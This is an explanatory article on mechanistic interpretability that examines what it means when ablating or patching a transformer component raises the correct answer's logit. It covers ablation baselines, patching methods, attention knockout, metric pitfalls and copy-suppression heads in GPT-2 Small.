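# Negative connections in transformers: what it means when removing a component raises the correct answer's logit

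## How a transformer's parts add up to a prediction, and how they are removed

A transformer, the type of neural network behind present-day large language models, receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, as a candidate for the next token. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain a model's outputs by its internal parts, often test a part by removing it and running the model again. The correct answer's logit falls if the part was helping, but removing some parts makes it rise. A negative connection is the route by which a part whose removal raises the logit reaches the output or another part. The meaning of this rise depends on how the parts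 combine and exactly how the researcher removed one.

### The residual stream

The model first looks up a vector for each token, its embedding. Every layer then adds two more vectors at each token position. One comes from the attention heads, which bring in information from earlier positions, and the other from the MLP layer (multilayer perceptron), a small network that works on each position by itself. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, use the name residual stream for the running total, which at any depth is simply the embedding plus everything that earlier layers have written:

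final stream = embedding + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + … + a_L + m_L

Here aₗ and mₗ are the vectors that the attention heads and the MLP of layer l add, and L is the number of layers. A later layer can cancel an earlier layer's output only by adding its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of this in some MLP neurons whose output weights point nearly opposite to their input weights, so that each neuron reads a signal and writes its negative. They tentatively suggested that such neurons clear space in the stream for other information.

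To make a prediction, the model normalises the stream at the last position (shifts and rescales the vector to a standard size) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix. That matrix holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary, and the token's logit is the dot product of its vector with the normalised stream. Because the stream is a sum, the logit is also a sum, apart from the normalisation, and its terms can be negative. For example, if three parts contribute +4, +1 and −2 to the logit of "Mary", the logit is 3. Removing the third part while holding the other two fixed raises it to 5.

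Newer transformers with gated MLPs and a normalisation step before each sub-layer have the same additive structure. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) describes this structure and treats it as the property that makes attribution to individual modules possible.

### What an attention head does

Most of the early work on negative components studied GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Attention is usually described as concatenating the heads' results and multiplying them by one matrix, which is algebraically the same as computing each head's output separately and adding the outputs. A researcher can therefore single out one head, such as L10H7 (head 7 of layer 10, counting from zero), and examine what it adds.

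A head performs two operations. The first, the QK part (for query and key), determines where the head attends. The head computes a query vector from the stream at the current position and a key vector from the stream at each position up to and including it. The dot products of query and keys go through a softmax, which yields attention weights that are never negative and sum to one. The second, the OV part (for output and value), determines what the head writes once it attends somewhere. In symbols, the output at position i is

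Σⱼ A(i,j) · W_OV · x(j)

where x(j) is the stream at position j, A(i,j) the attention weight on it, and W_OV the head's combined value and output matrix. Elhage and colleagues treat the two operations as separable: if one runs the model, stores the attention weights and holds them fixed, each head's output becomes a linear function of the stream it reads.

Attention weights cannot be negative, so the OV part must determine the sign of what a head writes toward a token. A strong attention weight on "Mary" does not determine whether the head raises or lowers the logit of "Mary". In the one-layer model that Elhage and colleagues examined, 10 of 12 heads appeared to copy, meaning that attending to a token tends to raise its logit. GPT-2 Small also contains heads that tend to lower the logit of the token they attend to.

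A head's output contributes to the logits directly and also reaches later heads through the residual stream, where it can enter their values, keys or queries. Through keys and queries, it changes where a later head attends, so an early head may change the answer even if its own output has no component in the answer's direction.

Direct logit attribution measures only what a component itself writes toward a token, as the dot product of the component's output with the token's unembedding vector. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives this formula and splits it by source position. A head's output is a weighted sum over positions, so each source position j contributes A(i,j) times the dot product of W_OV · x(j) with the unembedding vector. This term shows how much the head directly raised or lowered the answer's logit by attending to a particular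 word.

A single component can raise a logit in one context and lower it in another. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) applies the method to a model that places digits in a grid, and finds a head that lowers a digit's logit in every cell of a column that already contains that digit. The same head raises the digit's logit when the column doesn't yet contain it.

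The method is approximate because the final normalisation's scaling factor depends on the whole stream, and so on every component at once. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) explicitly replaces the normalisation with its linear approximation around the actual stream, then drops that correction too. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied GPT-2 Small, acknowledges that for the same reason its dot products are not properly scaled, but the more complicated corrections it tried gave similar correlations.

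### A test sentence and four metrics

The paper by Wang and colleagues also introduced indirect object identification (IOI), the task used for much of the later evidence. Its standard sentence is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". IO is the indirect object, Mary. S is the subject, John, whose first and second appearances are labeled S1 and S2. END is the last position, here the word "to", where the model makes its prediction. They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, all of them single tokens, and described the intended solution as finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice and outputting the other.

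Logits have no fixed zero point, since adding the same number to all of them leaves every probability unchanged. The logit difference, here logit(IO) − logit(S), is unaffected by such a shift. It also cancels the effect of any component that favours names in general and raises the logits of Mary and John equally. Across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 Small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 and preferred IO to S in 99.3 percent of them. On a sentence with exactly that difference, Mary is about 35 times as probable as John (e to the power 3.56).

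The mean probability of IO was nonetheless only 49 percent, because probability spreads over the whole vocabulary and many words other than names can follow "gave a drink to". Probability also responds unevenly to what a component writes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that adding 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. The logit difference changes by 2 in both cases if the other logit stays the same, and this is their main reason for preferring the logit difference.

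Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the full output distributions of the normal and altered runs. It takes the logarithm of each token's probability in the normal run divided by its probability in the altered run, then averages these logarithms, weighted by the normal run's probabilities. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Each of the four metrics (logit, logit difference, probability and KL divergence) can mislead about negative components in a different way.

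### Removing a component

An ablation replaces a component's output with another value, called the baseline. The simplest baseline is zero. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, trace zero ablation of attention heads to Michel and colleagues, who in 2019 switched off the 144 heads of the language model BERT one at a time and found that most mattered little.

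Zero is an arbitrary choice, however. Later layers may rely on a head's average output as a constant background, and removing it disturbs them even if the head carried nothing relevant to the task. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy and used mean ablation, which replaces a component's output with its average over a reference set of prompts. This removes only the information that varies across the set, so the choice of set determines what is removed. Averaging over IOI sentences would have preserved the fact that one name occurs twice, which is the information the task depends on. They instead averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, separately for each template so that grammatical information was preserved.

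Resample ablation takes the replacement from a run on one other prompt rather than from an average. It is one direction of a more general technique, activation patching, in which the researcher copies an internal value from one run into another. The technique starts from two prompts, a clean one on which the model gives the answer of interest and a corrupted one that changes some key fact. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs for the version called denoising:

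1. Run the model on the clean prompt ("The Eiffel Tower is in") and store the components' outputs.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt ("The Colosseum is in") and record the logits.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again with one component's output overwritten by its stored clean value, and see how far "Paris" recovers.

Noising instead puts a corrupted value into the clean run, which is the same as resample ablation. Noising and denoising can identify different components, as Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate with a component C that fires only if A and B both do. Corrupting either A or B breaks the output, so noising identifies both, while restoring only one of them in a corrupted run has no effect because the other is still corrupted. If C needs only one of the two, noising A alone has no effect because B still activates C, but denoising either one restores the answer.

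The choice of corrupted prompt matters as much as the direction. For IOI, Zhang and Nanda replaced S2 with the other name, which gives "Mary gave a drink to" and makes John the right answer. A value from that run can carry information that favors John, the wrong answer to the original prompt, whereas a value from a sentence about Alice, Bob and Charlie carries no information about Mary or John. Both replacements remove the component's original output, but their effects may differ in size.

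### Removing a single connection

Replacing a head's output changes the input to every later component, and all of them recompute. The resulting change in the prediction is the head's total effect. Path patching, introduced by Wang and colleagues, restricts the change to a chosen route from a sender to a receiver. The sender is one head, and the receiver may be the queries of a later head or the final residual stream just before the logits. They first run the original and alternative prompts and store the outputs of all heads. They then rerun the original prompt with the sender set to its alternative value and every other head frozen at its original one, and record what arrives at the receiver. Finally, they rerun the original prompt, insert only this recorded value at the receiver, and let everything after it recompute.

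With the final stream as receiver, the method measures what the authors call a direct effect on the logits. This is slightly broader than the effect measured by direct logit attribution, because the procedure freezes the heads but recomputes the MLP layers. A head's influence on the logits through a later MLP therefore counts as direct in path patching but is not included in direct logit attribution's dot product. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) generalised the technique to any set of paths by rewriting the network so that each path has its own copy of the input. Heimersheim and Nanda note a use relevant to suppression. If component A writes to the output and component B reads from A and partly cancels it, ordinary patching cannot distinguish this from a simple chain in which A acts through B. Path patching can, because A has its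 own connection to the output only in the first case.

Attention knockout cuts a connection between positions. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) set the attention score from one position to another to minus infinity in all heads of a layer, so that the softmax gives it a weight of zero. They did this for a window of neighbouring layers at a time and reported the relative change in the predicted answer's probability. On factual prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", stopping the last position from attending to the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers lowered that probability by up to 60 percent in the 48-layer GPT-2 and GPT-J.

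The weights in each head must still sum to one, so knockout also increases the attention on the remaining positions. Zeng and colleagues cite this as a reason to rescale value vectors instead, which changes one position's contribution to the head's output without affecting the others. Researchers still use knockout, including on connections they suspect of doing harm. *Back to the Question* (2026) blocks text positions from attending to irrelevant images and measures the share of distraction-induced errors that this corrects.

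### Which sign means suppression

The removal effect of a component or connection is the metric after removal minus the metric before it. If the metric is the correct answer's logit or the logit difference, a positive effect means that the part was lowering that metric, and the connection is negative for that metric, baseline and set of prompts. Wang and colleagues use the same sign convention. When they patched values from three-name sentences into IOI sentences, patching L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0 caused large drops in logit difference, and patching L10H7 and L11H10 caused large increases.

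Zhang and Nanda subtract the corrupted run's score from the patched run's, so a helpful head scores above zero and a suppressive one below. They also divide by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, so that 1 means full recovery. When Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues attribute a single prediction to paths, they report the change in loss. Loss is high when the correct token has low probability, so removing a suppressive path lowers it, and the effect is again negative.

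| What the researcher reports | Helpful component | Suppressive component |
|---|---|---|
| Direct logit attribution to the correct answer | above zero | below zero |
| Change in logit difference after ablation or noising | below zero | above zero |
| Change in logit difference after denoising | above zero | below zero |
| Change in loss after ablation or noising | above zero | below zero |
| KL divergence from the normal run after ablation or noising | above zero | above zero |

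Reversing the sign of a denoising score does not give the exact removal effect, because the other components hold corrupted values in one experiment and clean values in the other. The score in the last row has no sign to reverse.

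## What a rise in the correct answer's logit does and does not show

If replacing a component's output with a baseline raises the correct answer's logit, the component was lowering that logit relative to the baseline, on average over the prompts tested. Because this measurement only compares the model's outputs with and without the replacement, it doesn't show how the component lowered the logit or that the model would be better without it.

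The average can also hide opposite effects. If removing a component changes the correct answer's logit by +3 on 40 prompts and by −1 on 60 others, the mean change is +0.6, although the component was helping on most of the prompts. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sink Interpretation*, measured a similar case in a transformer that controls a simulated robot and plans 50 actions at a time, with one token for each. They replaced the value vectors of the first and last action tokens with vectors pointing in directions taken from another scene. The overall success rate across 250 episodes fell by 3.6 percentage points, which is within statistical error, but the rate fell by 18 points for opening a cabinet and rose by 14 points for opening a drawer. Some of this spread is probably noise, since each task had only 50 episodes and two runs of the same policy disagree on 7 to 11 percent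 of episode outcomes.

A positive removal effect is also weak evidence of a fault. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a component that always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1. In the IOI sentence, the repeated name is John, so the component adds 1 to the logit difference in favour of Mary. On texts where the repeated name is the right continuation, the component would lower the correct answer's logit by 1, and ablating it on only those texts would show a negative connection. L10H7 in GPT-2 Small lowers Mary's logit in IOI, but we can't tell whether this is an error without examining its behaviour on other text.

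### One removal on several metrics

Several of the ways that removing a component can raise the correct answer's logit differ only in what the component wrote toward other tokens, and comparing metrics is enough to tell them apart. For the IOI sentence with a three-token vocabulary, the logits in the normal run are 3 for Mary, 1.5 for John and 0 for a third token, so Mary's probability is 0.79. The table shows the result of setting one head's output to zero while everything else stays fixed.

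| What the removed head wrote | Logits after removal (Mary, John, other) | Logit difference | P(Mary) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (normal run) | 3, 1.5, 0 | 1.5 | 0.79 |
| −2 on Mary, −0.5 on John | 5, 2, 0 | 3 | 0.95 |
| −2 on all three tokens | 5, 3.5, 2 | 1.5 | 0.79 |
| −2 on both names | 5, 3.5, 0 | 1.5 | 0.81 |
| +1 on John | 3, 0.5, 0 | 2.5 | 0.88 |

The head that wrote −2 on Mary and −0.5 on John made the correct answer less likely, and removing it raises all the metrics. Removing the head that wrote −2 on all three tokens also raises Mary's logit by 2, but that head had no influence on the prediction. Heimersheim and Nanda call the raw logit a somewhat unprincipled metric for this reason, though they add that it tends to work in practice. Their partial remedy is to shift the logits so that their mean over the vocabulary is zero, which removes any contribution that is equal on all tokens.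 TransformerLens, a software library for these experiments, does this by default.

The logit difference removes the contribution of the head that wrote −2 on both names, but centring does not, because the head left the rest of the vocabulary unchanged. Removing the head raises the probability only from 0.79 to 0.81 here because the third token had little probability to lose. In GPT-2 Small, where many words other than names compete, a head that lowered both names would have more effect on the probability. Such a head has a negative connection to the answer when we measure whether the model outputs Mary at all, but none when we measure which of the two names it ranks higher.

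Removing the head that wrote +1 on John raises Mary's probability to 0.88 and leaves her logit at 3. This head promoted a rival. Its connection is negative for the probability and for the logit difference but not for the answer's logit, so the separate logits of both names identify it. Log probability makes the distinction especially hard to see, as an exact identity shows:

log P(Mary) = logit(Mary) − log(sum of the exponentials of all logits)

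Removing the head that wrote −2 on Mary raises the first term by 2 and the second by 1.81, so the log probability rises by 0.19. Removing the head that wrote +1 on John leaves the first term unchanged and lowers the second by 0.12, so the log probability rises by 0.12. The two increases look similar, although only the first head wrote to Mary's logit. Heimersheim and Nanda list this among the pitfalls of log probability, and suggest that changing the correct answer's logit and changing another answer's logit probably have different mechanisms and may be better tracked separately.

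The logit difference can mislead too, because it rises whenever the wrong answer's logit falls by more than the right answer's. Suppose the correct name is Mary, but the model gives Mary a logit of 1 and John a logit of 4. If an intervention damages the model and halves both logits, the logit difference goes from −3 to −1.5. This looks like an improvement, even though Mary's logit has fallen to 0.5. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that this is a particular risk in corrupted runs, where the model usually gives the wrong answer a high probability and any indiscriminate damage pushes its output distribution back toward uniform. Checking the individual logits reveals the problem here as well.

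When a question has more than two possible answers, some researchers measure the correct answer's logit relative to the average logit of the options. Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, studied how a persona in the prompt, such as "good student" or "Asian student", changes a small Llama model's answers to four-option multiple-choice questions. They measured the change in the correct option's logit after patching, minus the change in the mean logit of all four options. They chose this metric because a component can support the correct answer by lowering the logits of the wrong options, and the correct option's logit alone doesn't show that effect.

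Because the mean includes the correct option, this metric equals 0.75 times the difference between the change in the correct option's logit and the average change in the three wrong ones. Removing a head that added 1 to each wrong option's logit gives +0.75, and removing one that subtracted 2 from all four gives zero. The metric is therefore unaffected by uniform shifts and does reflect increases to the wrong options, but researchers also need the change in the correct option's own logit to tell whether a component lowered the correct option or raised the others.

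### Effects that pass through later components

In the table every head acted on the logits directly, but a part can also lower the answer's logit through later components.

Removing an early head A can raise Mary's logit even if A's output has no component in Mary's direction. A might feed a later head B that suppresses Mary, writing −2 on Mary with A's output and 0 without it. Or A might weaken a later head C that promotes Mary. C would write +3 on Mary without A, but A's output draws part of C's attention elsewhere, so C writes only +1. In both cases, removing A raises Mary's logit from 3 to 5 and all four metrics in the table are identical, so the researcher has to look inside the model to tell them apart.

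Path patching from A to the final residual stream, with the later heads frozen, tests whether A lowers the correct answer's logit directly. If the logit still rises, A has a direct negative connection to the logits, as L10H7 does in IOI. If the rise disappears, it depended on later heads, and patching the route from A into each of them in turn shows which ones. The next comparison is between the receiving head's direct contribution to Mary's logit with and without A. If removing A changes that contribution from −2 to 0, the head was using A's output to suppress the answer. If it changes from +1 to +3, the head supports the answer and A may have been inhibiting it. Later components can also respond to the disturbance that an ablation causes, however, so a head that contributes more after the removal was not necessarily inhibited by A.

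Poonia and Jain's experiment shows how much a total effect can differ from a direct one. They measured each MLP layer's direct effect by swapping its output only in the residual stream just before the final normalisation, so that no later layer could respond to the change. Only MLP layers near the end of the network had any direct effect, while full patching gave large effects for MLP layers 1 to 3. The early layers' influence must therefore have passed through later components, and Poonia and Jain trace it to attention layers in the middle of the network.

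They also infer that the replaced components were introducing bias that hampered the model's reasoning, because copying activations from a neutral persona into a run with the persona "Asian student" or "white student" raised the correct answer's logit. However, they had kept only the questions that the model answered correctly with the neutral persona and incorrectly with the other. On those questions, copying the neutral persona's activations should raise the correct answer's logit for almost any component that carries the difference between the personas. On questions where the neutral persona was wrong and the other was right, copying activations for the same components would probably lower it. The experiment locates the components through which the persona acts, but the direction of the effect follows largely from the choice of questions.

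A component can also affect the answer through the final normalisation, without writing toward the answer. Suppose the dot products with the unembedding vectors are 6 for Mary, 3 for John and 0 for the third token, and the normalisation divides them by 2, giving logits of 3, 1.5 and 0. Removing a component that wrote nothing in these directions but lengthened the residual stream vector might reduce the divisor to 1.5, which would make the logits 4, 2 and 0. Mary's logit would rise by 1, the logit difference between Mary and John would rise from 1.5 to 2, and Mary's probability would rise from 0.79 to 0.87.

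None of the four metrics rules out rescaling as the cause of the rise, because rescaling multiplies the differences between logits as well as the logits. Repeating the removal with the divisor held at its value from the normal run tests for this. If the rise vanishes, the component was lowering the model's confidence in general, and it affected Mary's logit because Mary was the top token. Removing the component would have raised the top token's logit just as much if that token had been wrong.

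### The sign depends on the baseline

If everything after a component stays fixed, replacing its output with a baseline changes the correct answer's logit by b − c, where c is what the component writes toward the answer and b is what the baseline writes. The logit therefore rises whenever c is smaller than b, even if c is positive. Suppose a head writes +1 toward the answer on the test prompts but +3 on average over the reference prompts. Replacing its output with zero lowers the logit by 1, while replacing it with the mean raises the logit by 2. Both results are correct, but the rise means that the head helps less than usual on these prompts, and it would be a mistake to call the head suppressive because of it. Direct logit attribution is a quick way to check, since it would give +1.

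In denoising experiments, the choice of corruption determines the state of all the other components while the researcher restores one of them. Zhang and Nanda compared token replacement, the name swap described earlier, with Gaussian noise. The noise method leaves the text unchanged and adds random numbers to the embedding of the second John, with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings. The researchers then restored the clean output of one attention head at a time and called a head detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average over all heads.

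Under Gaussian noise, L0H10 appeared harmful. Restoring it lowered the probability of the correct name and moved the model's output distribution further from that of the clean run, and both effects crossed the threshold. Its effect on the logit difference was also negative, but smaller. Under token replacement, L0H10 showed no such effect on any metric. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that L0H10 helps with the task. On normal prompts, the head is active at the second John, attends to the first one and signals that the name occurs twice.

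Zhang and Nanda suspect that the noise breaks the model's usual mechanism. L0H10 is in the first layer, so it reads the noised embeddings directly, and its normal attention pattern largely disappears in the noised run. The noise also disrupts the name movers, later heads that copy the name they attend to. On clean prompts they put 0.58 of their attention on Mary, but under noise they put 0.26 on Mary and 0.21 on the first John. Restoring the heads that normally steer the name movers recovered the full logit difference under token replacement (1.04, where 1 is the clean value) but only about half of it under noise (0.49). They acknowledge that the evidence is tentative, but it is consistent with the anomaly, since restoring a correct signal to a circuit that no longer works normally can push the output in the wrong direction.

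When two corruption methods disagree about the sign of a component's effect, the one that keeps the model's activations closer to normal deserves more weight. Zhang and Nanda recommend token replacement for this reason. They raise the same concern about ablations, which can also give later layers inputs they never received in training.

Intervening on only part of a component's output carries an additional risk. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) examined patches that replace a component's activation along a single direction and leave the rest unchanged. Such a direction can combine two unrelated ones. The clean and corrupted prompts differ along the first, but it has no effect on later parts of the model. The second can change the output, but it is dormant because both prompts have the same value on it. If the prompts differ by Δ along the first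 direction, patching along an equal mixture of the two shifts the activation by Δ/2 along each. The shift along the dormant direction changes the output, although neither direction transmitted the difference between the prompts in the normal run.

Makelov and colleagues found this in IOI. They used gradient descent to search for a direction that controls the prediction, and found one in an MLP layer that contributes almost nothing to the task. A rise in the answer's logit after patching such a direction could therefore come from a pathway the model was not using. Patching the whole component helps check for this. If that has no effect but patching one direction has a large effect, the direction may be illusory, or the component may contain two opposed signals that normally cancel, one of which would be a genuine negative connection. Makelov and colleagues consider it implausible that nearly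 every MLP layer between two communicating components contains such a pair, so they treat at least some of these directions as artefacts.

### Blocking an attention connection

When attention knockout blocks a token, the softmax divides the remaining weights by their sum, as *Scaling Graph Reasoning in Language Models with Learnable Graph Positional Encodings* (2026) derives. This introduces a baseline that researchers do not explicitly choose. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.6 to a token that adds nothing to the answer's logit, and 0.4 to a token that would add 5 at a weight of 1. The head contributes 0.4 × 5 = 2 to the logit. Blocking the first token raises the second token's weight to 1 and the head's contribution to 5. The answer's logit rises by 3, although the blocked connection wrote nothing against the answer.

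The general case shows what the rise measures. Let a be the weight on the blocked position, v what the head would write toward the answer from that position at full weight, and m the weighted average of the same quantity over the remaining positions. The head's contribution changes from a·v + (1 − a)·m to m, a change of

a · (m − v)

The result is the same as keeping all weights as they were and replacing the blocked position's value with the average of the others. The sign of the change therefore depends on whether the position writes less than that average, not on whether it writes for or against the answer. With the same weights, a blocked token that writes +1 for the answer also looks harmful, because blocking it raises the contribution from 2.6 to 5. Conversely, if the blocked token writes −1 and the remaining one writes −5, blocking lowers the contribution from −2.6 to −5, so a connection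 that wrote against the answer looks helpful.

The formula also explains a result in *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition* (2026), which compares two ways of deleting tokens from attention. When the retained and discarded tokens have similar average values, rescaling the remaining weights can keep the head's output nearly unchanged, even if the discarded tokens had received a large share of the attention. A small knockout effect may therefore mean only that the blocked tokens carried about the same content as the remaining ones.

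Value zeroing separates the two possibilities. The researcher sets the blocked position's value vector to zero and leaves the attention weights unchanged. This changes the head's contribution by −a·v. For blocked tokens that write 0, +1 and −1 in the examples above, the changes are 0, −0.6 and +0.6, so the logit rises only when the token's own contribution was negative. If a rise under knockout disappears under value zeroing, it came from the extra attention on other tokens. This may still be important, since the blocked token was diverting attention from a useful one, but it doesn't show that the blocked token's own contribution lowered the correct answer's logit.

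Zheng and colleagues applied both operations and a third one to the same token in their robot model, the token that marks the beginning of the input. It receives a large share of the attention, and its value vector is small and nearly the same in every scene. The unedited model succeeded in 107 of 250 episodes.

| Edit to the beginning-of-sequence token | Successes out of 250 | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
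|---|---|---|
| Attention blocked, other weights rescaled | 116 | +3.6 (−1.5 to +8.7) |
| Value set to zero, weights kept | 140 | +13.2 (+7.0 to +19.4) |
| Value taken from another scene, weights kept | 107 | 0.0 (−4.6 to +4.6) |

This counts as a negative connection when the baseline is zero, but it has no measurable effect when the baseline comes from another scene. The difference suggests that the harm, if there was any, came from a constant that the token supplies in every scene rather than from information about the current one. Blocking the attention would have missed most of the gain, so rescaling can hide a rise as well as create one. A second run of the zeroing experiment gave +6.0 points, at the edge of statistical significance, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Zheng and colleagues do not settle on a mechanism or generalise beyond this version of the model.

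Another approach is to keep the knockout and add controls that cause a similar redistribution of attention. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) includes knockouts of other kinds of connections in the same layers, because the method changes the computation itself and not the input. In *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026), the main intervention stops an identity's tokens from attending to an item associated with that identity, and the control stops the tokens of a non-associated identity from attending to the same item. If only the main intervention changes the model's preference, redistribution in general is an unlikely cause. The control is convincing only if the two connections have similar attention weights, because the factor a in the formula scales the whole effect. For example, blocking a connection with a weight of 0.02 reveals little about what happens when 0.6 of the attention moves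 elsewhere.

Without such checks, it is easy to read more into a knockout result than its sign alone can support. In *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*, Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) trained small models on grid puzzles and blocked attention to the instructions, the worked examples or the test grid, in windows of five layers. They measured the change in the average log probability of the correct answer's tokens and interpreted any increase as the removal of a competing signal. An increase could equally come from more attention to the rest of the prompt, or from a fall in the logits of rival tokens. In one of their models, the effect of the worked examples changed sign from layer to layer, which is hard to explain if the examples simply compete with the answer. Nishat and colleagues present these measurements as exploratory and do not base their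 main conclusions on them.

The same ambiguity affects knockouts that correct a model's mistakes, such as those in *Back to the Question*. *Back to the Question* blocks attention to irrelevant images in two conditions, one for text tokens only and one for every group of tokens. Comparing the two helps to locate the route the distraction takes. In either condition, though, the answer might become correct because the model loses misleading content or because it attends more to the relevant image. Setting the irrelevant images' value vectors to zero would help to distinguish these explanations.

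### Two meanings of "inhibitory"

Papers that label connections by sign use different conventions, and "inhibitory" is the most confusing label. An inhibitory connection usually means one that suppresses its target, so removing the source raises the target. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, uses the word for the reverse, where removing the source lowers the target. He studied Geneformer and scGPT, two transformers trained on gene-expression data from individual cells. He used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's activations as a small number of active features, then set one feature at a time to zero and recorded how features in later layers changed.

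For Geneformer, this gave 52,116 connections that passed Kendiukhov's thresholds for size and consistency. Of these, 80.1 percent had a negative sign, meaning that the later feature became weaker when he removed the earlier one. He calls these connections inhibitory. For example, removing a DNA-repair feature in the first layer weakened a DNA-damage feature in the next layer by 1.87 standard deviations. Under the definition used for language models, these connections are positive, because the source supports the target. This fits Kendiukhov's inference that the features carry information that later ones need. The "inhibitory dominance" he reports is therefore evidence that support is more common than suppression in these models.

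The connections he calls excitatory correspond to suppression. They make up about 20 percent of connections in Geneformer and 34.5 percent in scGPT, and he attributes them to the release of later features from suppression. Another possible explanation is that his autoencoders keep exactly the 32 strongest features at each position and set all others to zero. If an ablation pushes one feature out of the top 32, another takes its place and its recorded activation rises from zero, even if nothing in the model was suppressing it. Comparing the features' values before this selection step would show how many of the apparent releases remain.

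Heimersheim and Nanda use "inhibition" to mean lowering the logits of rival tokens, which raises the correct answer's probability. In the literature on indirect object identification (IOI), inhibition heads reduce the attention that later heads give to a name, and removing them makes the correct answer less likely. To compare results across papers, a reader has to find out what the researchers removed, what they measured, and whether the measurement went up or down.

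## Heads that write against the answer: copy suppression in GPT-2 Small

The best-studied negative connections run from two attention heads, L10H7 and L11H10, directly to the logits of GPT-2 Small. Wang and colleagues found them while tracing the IOI circuit backward from its output. When they path-patched each head's direct path to the logits, only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0 raise the logit difference between Mary and John, while L10H7 and L11H10 lower it.

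L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0 are the name movers. From the last position they attend mostly to Mary, and the more they attend to a name, the more they write in the direction of its unembedding vector.

The researchers calculated a copy score from the weights to check that the heads copy names in general, not just in these sentences. They took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP layer and multiplied it by the head's OV matrix, as if the head attended only to that name. They converted the result into logits and checked whether the name was among the top five. It was in more than 95 percent of 1,000 samples for each name mover, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

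L10H7 and L11H10 also attend to Mary, but they write in the opposite direction. Repeating the calculation with the sign of the OV matrix reversed gives a negative copy score, the share of samples in which the name is among the five tokens the head lowers most. These heads scored 98 percent, compared with 12 percent for an average head. Wang and colleagues named them negative name mover heads and speculated that they help the model "hedge", which would limit its loss when the predicted name is wrong.

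### What L10H7 does on ordinary text

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Copy Suppression*, studied L10H7 on OpenWebText, an open reproduction of the web text used to train GPT-2. They concluded that suppressing names in IOI is one case of a more general behaviour, copy suppression. Their example is the prompt "All's fair in love and", which should continue with "war":

1. Earlier layers predict a token that already appears in the context, in this case "love".
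2. At the last position, L10H7 attends back to the earlier "love".
3. L10H7 writes in the direction opposite to the unembedding vector of "love", which lowers that token's logit.

The head doesn't need to promote "war". Lowering the logit of "love" frees probability for all the other tokens, including the right one.

The second step is possible because the residual stream already contains predictions before the last layer. An earlier head that promotes "love" adds a vector at "and" that points partly along the unembedding vector of "love". L10H7 computes its query from this stream, and its keys encode the identities of the earlier tokens. If the QK weights match a token's unembedding vector with the key of the same token, the head attends to the earlier token that the model is about to copy. Ablating the name movers therefore leaves L10H7 with less to suppress, which is one way that later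 components compensate for an ablation.

McDougall and colleagues first looked for copy suppression at the text positions where ablating L10H7 increased the loss most. They sampled from the top 5 percent of positions, which accounted for half of the head's total reduction in loss. They counted a case as copy suppression if one of the ten tokens the model favoured most just before L10H7 appeared in the context, was among the two tokens the head attended to most, and was among the ten whose logits the head lowered most. They identified the favoured tokens with the logit lens, which multiplies an intermediate residual stream by the unembedding matrix as if the model ended there.

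Eighty percent of the sampled cases met all three conditions. In one, the text reads "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess passwords", and the head suppresses the wrong continuation "Adobe" after "easy-to-guess". The sample covers only positions where the head helped, so it can't show what the head does elsewhere.

They also measured how much of the head's effect passes through later components. Ablating only the direct path to the logits raised the average loss by about 0.010, from around 3.03, while ablating only the indirect paths raised it by about 0.0016. Most of the benefit therefore comes from what L10H7 writes directly to the logits, and they focus the rest of their analysis on this direct effect.

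### Evidence from the weights

The OV matrix determines which logits the head would change if it attended to a given token. McDougall and colleagues calculated this for every token in the vocabulary:

W_U · W_OV · MLP₀(W_E)

W_U is the unembedding matrix, W_OV is the head's OV matrix, and MLP₀(W_E) is the output of the first MLP layer for each token's embedding. This output replaces the raw embedding because later parts of GPT-2 Small mostly rely on it to identify tokens. Deleting the raw embedding from the residual stream just after the first MLP layer lowered the loss slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044.

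Each column of the resulting matrix shows how attention to one token changes every logit, and the diagonal entry is the change to that token's own logit. The diagonal entry was among the ten most negative in its column for 84.7 percent of tokens, and in the lowest 5 percent for 98.9 percent. Similarly, in real text, when L10H7 gave a token more than 10 percent of its attention, that token was among the ten the head suppressed most in 78 percent of cases.

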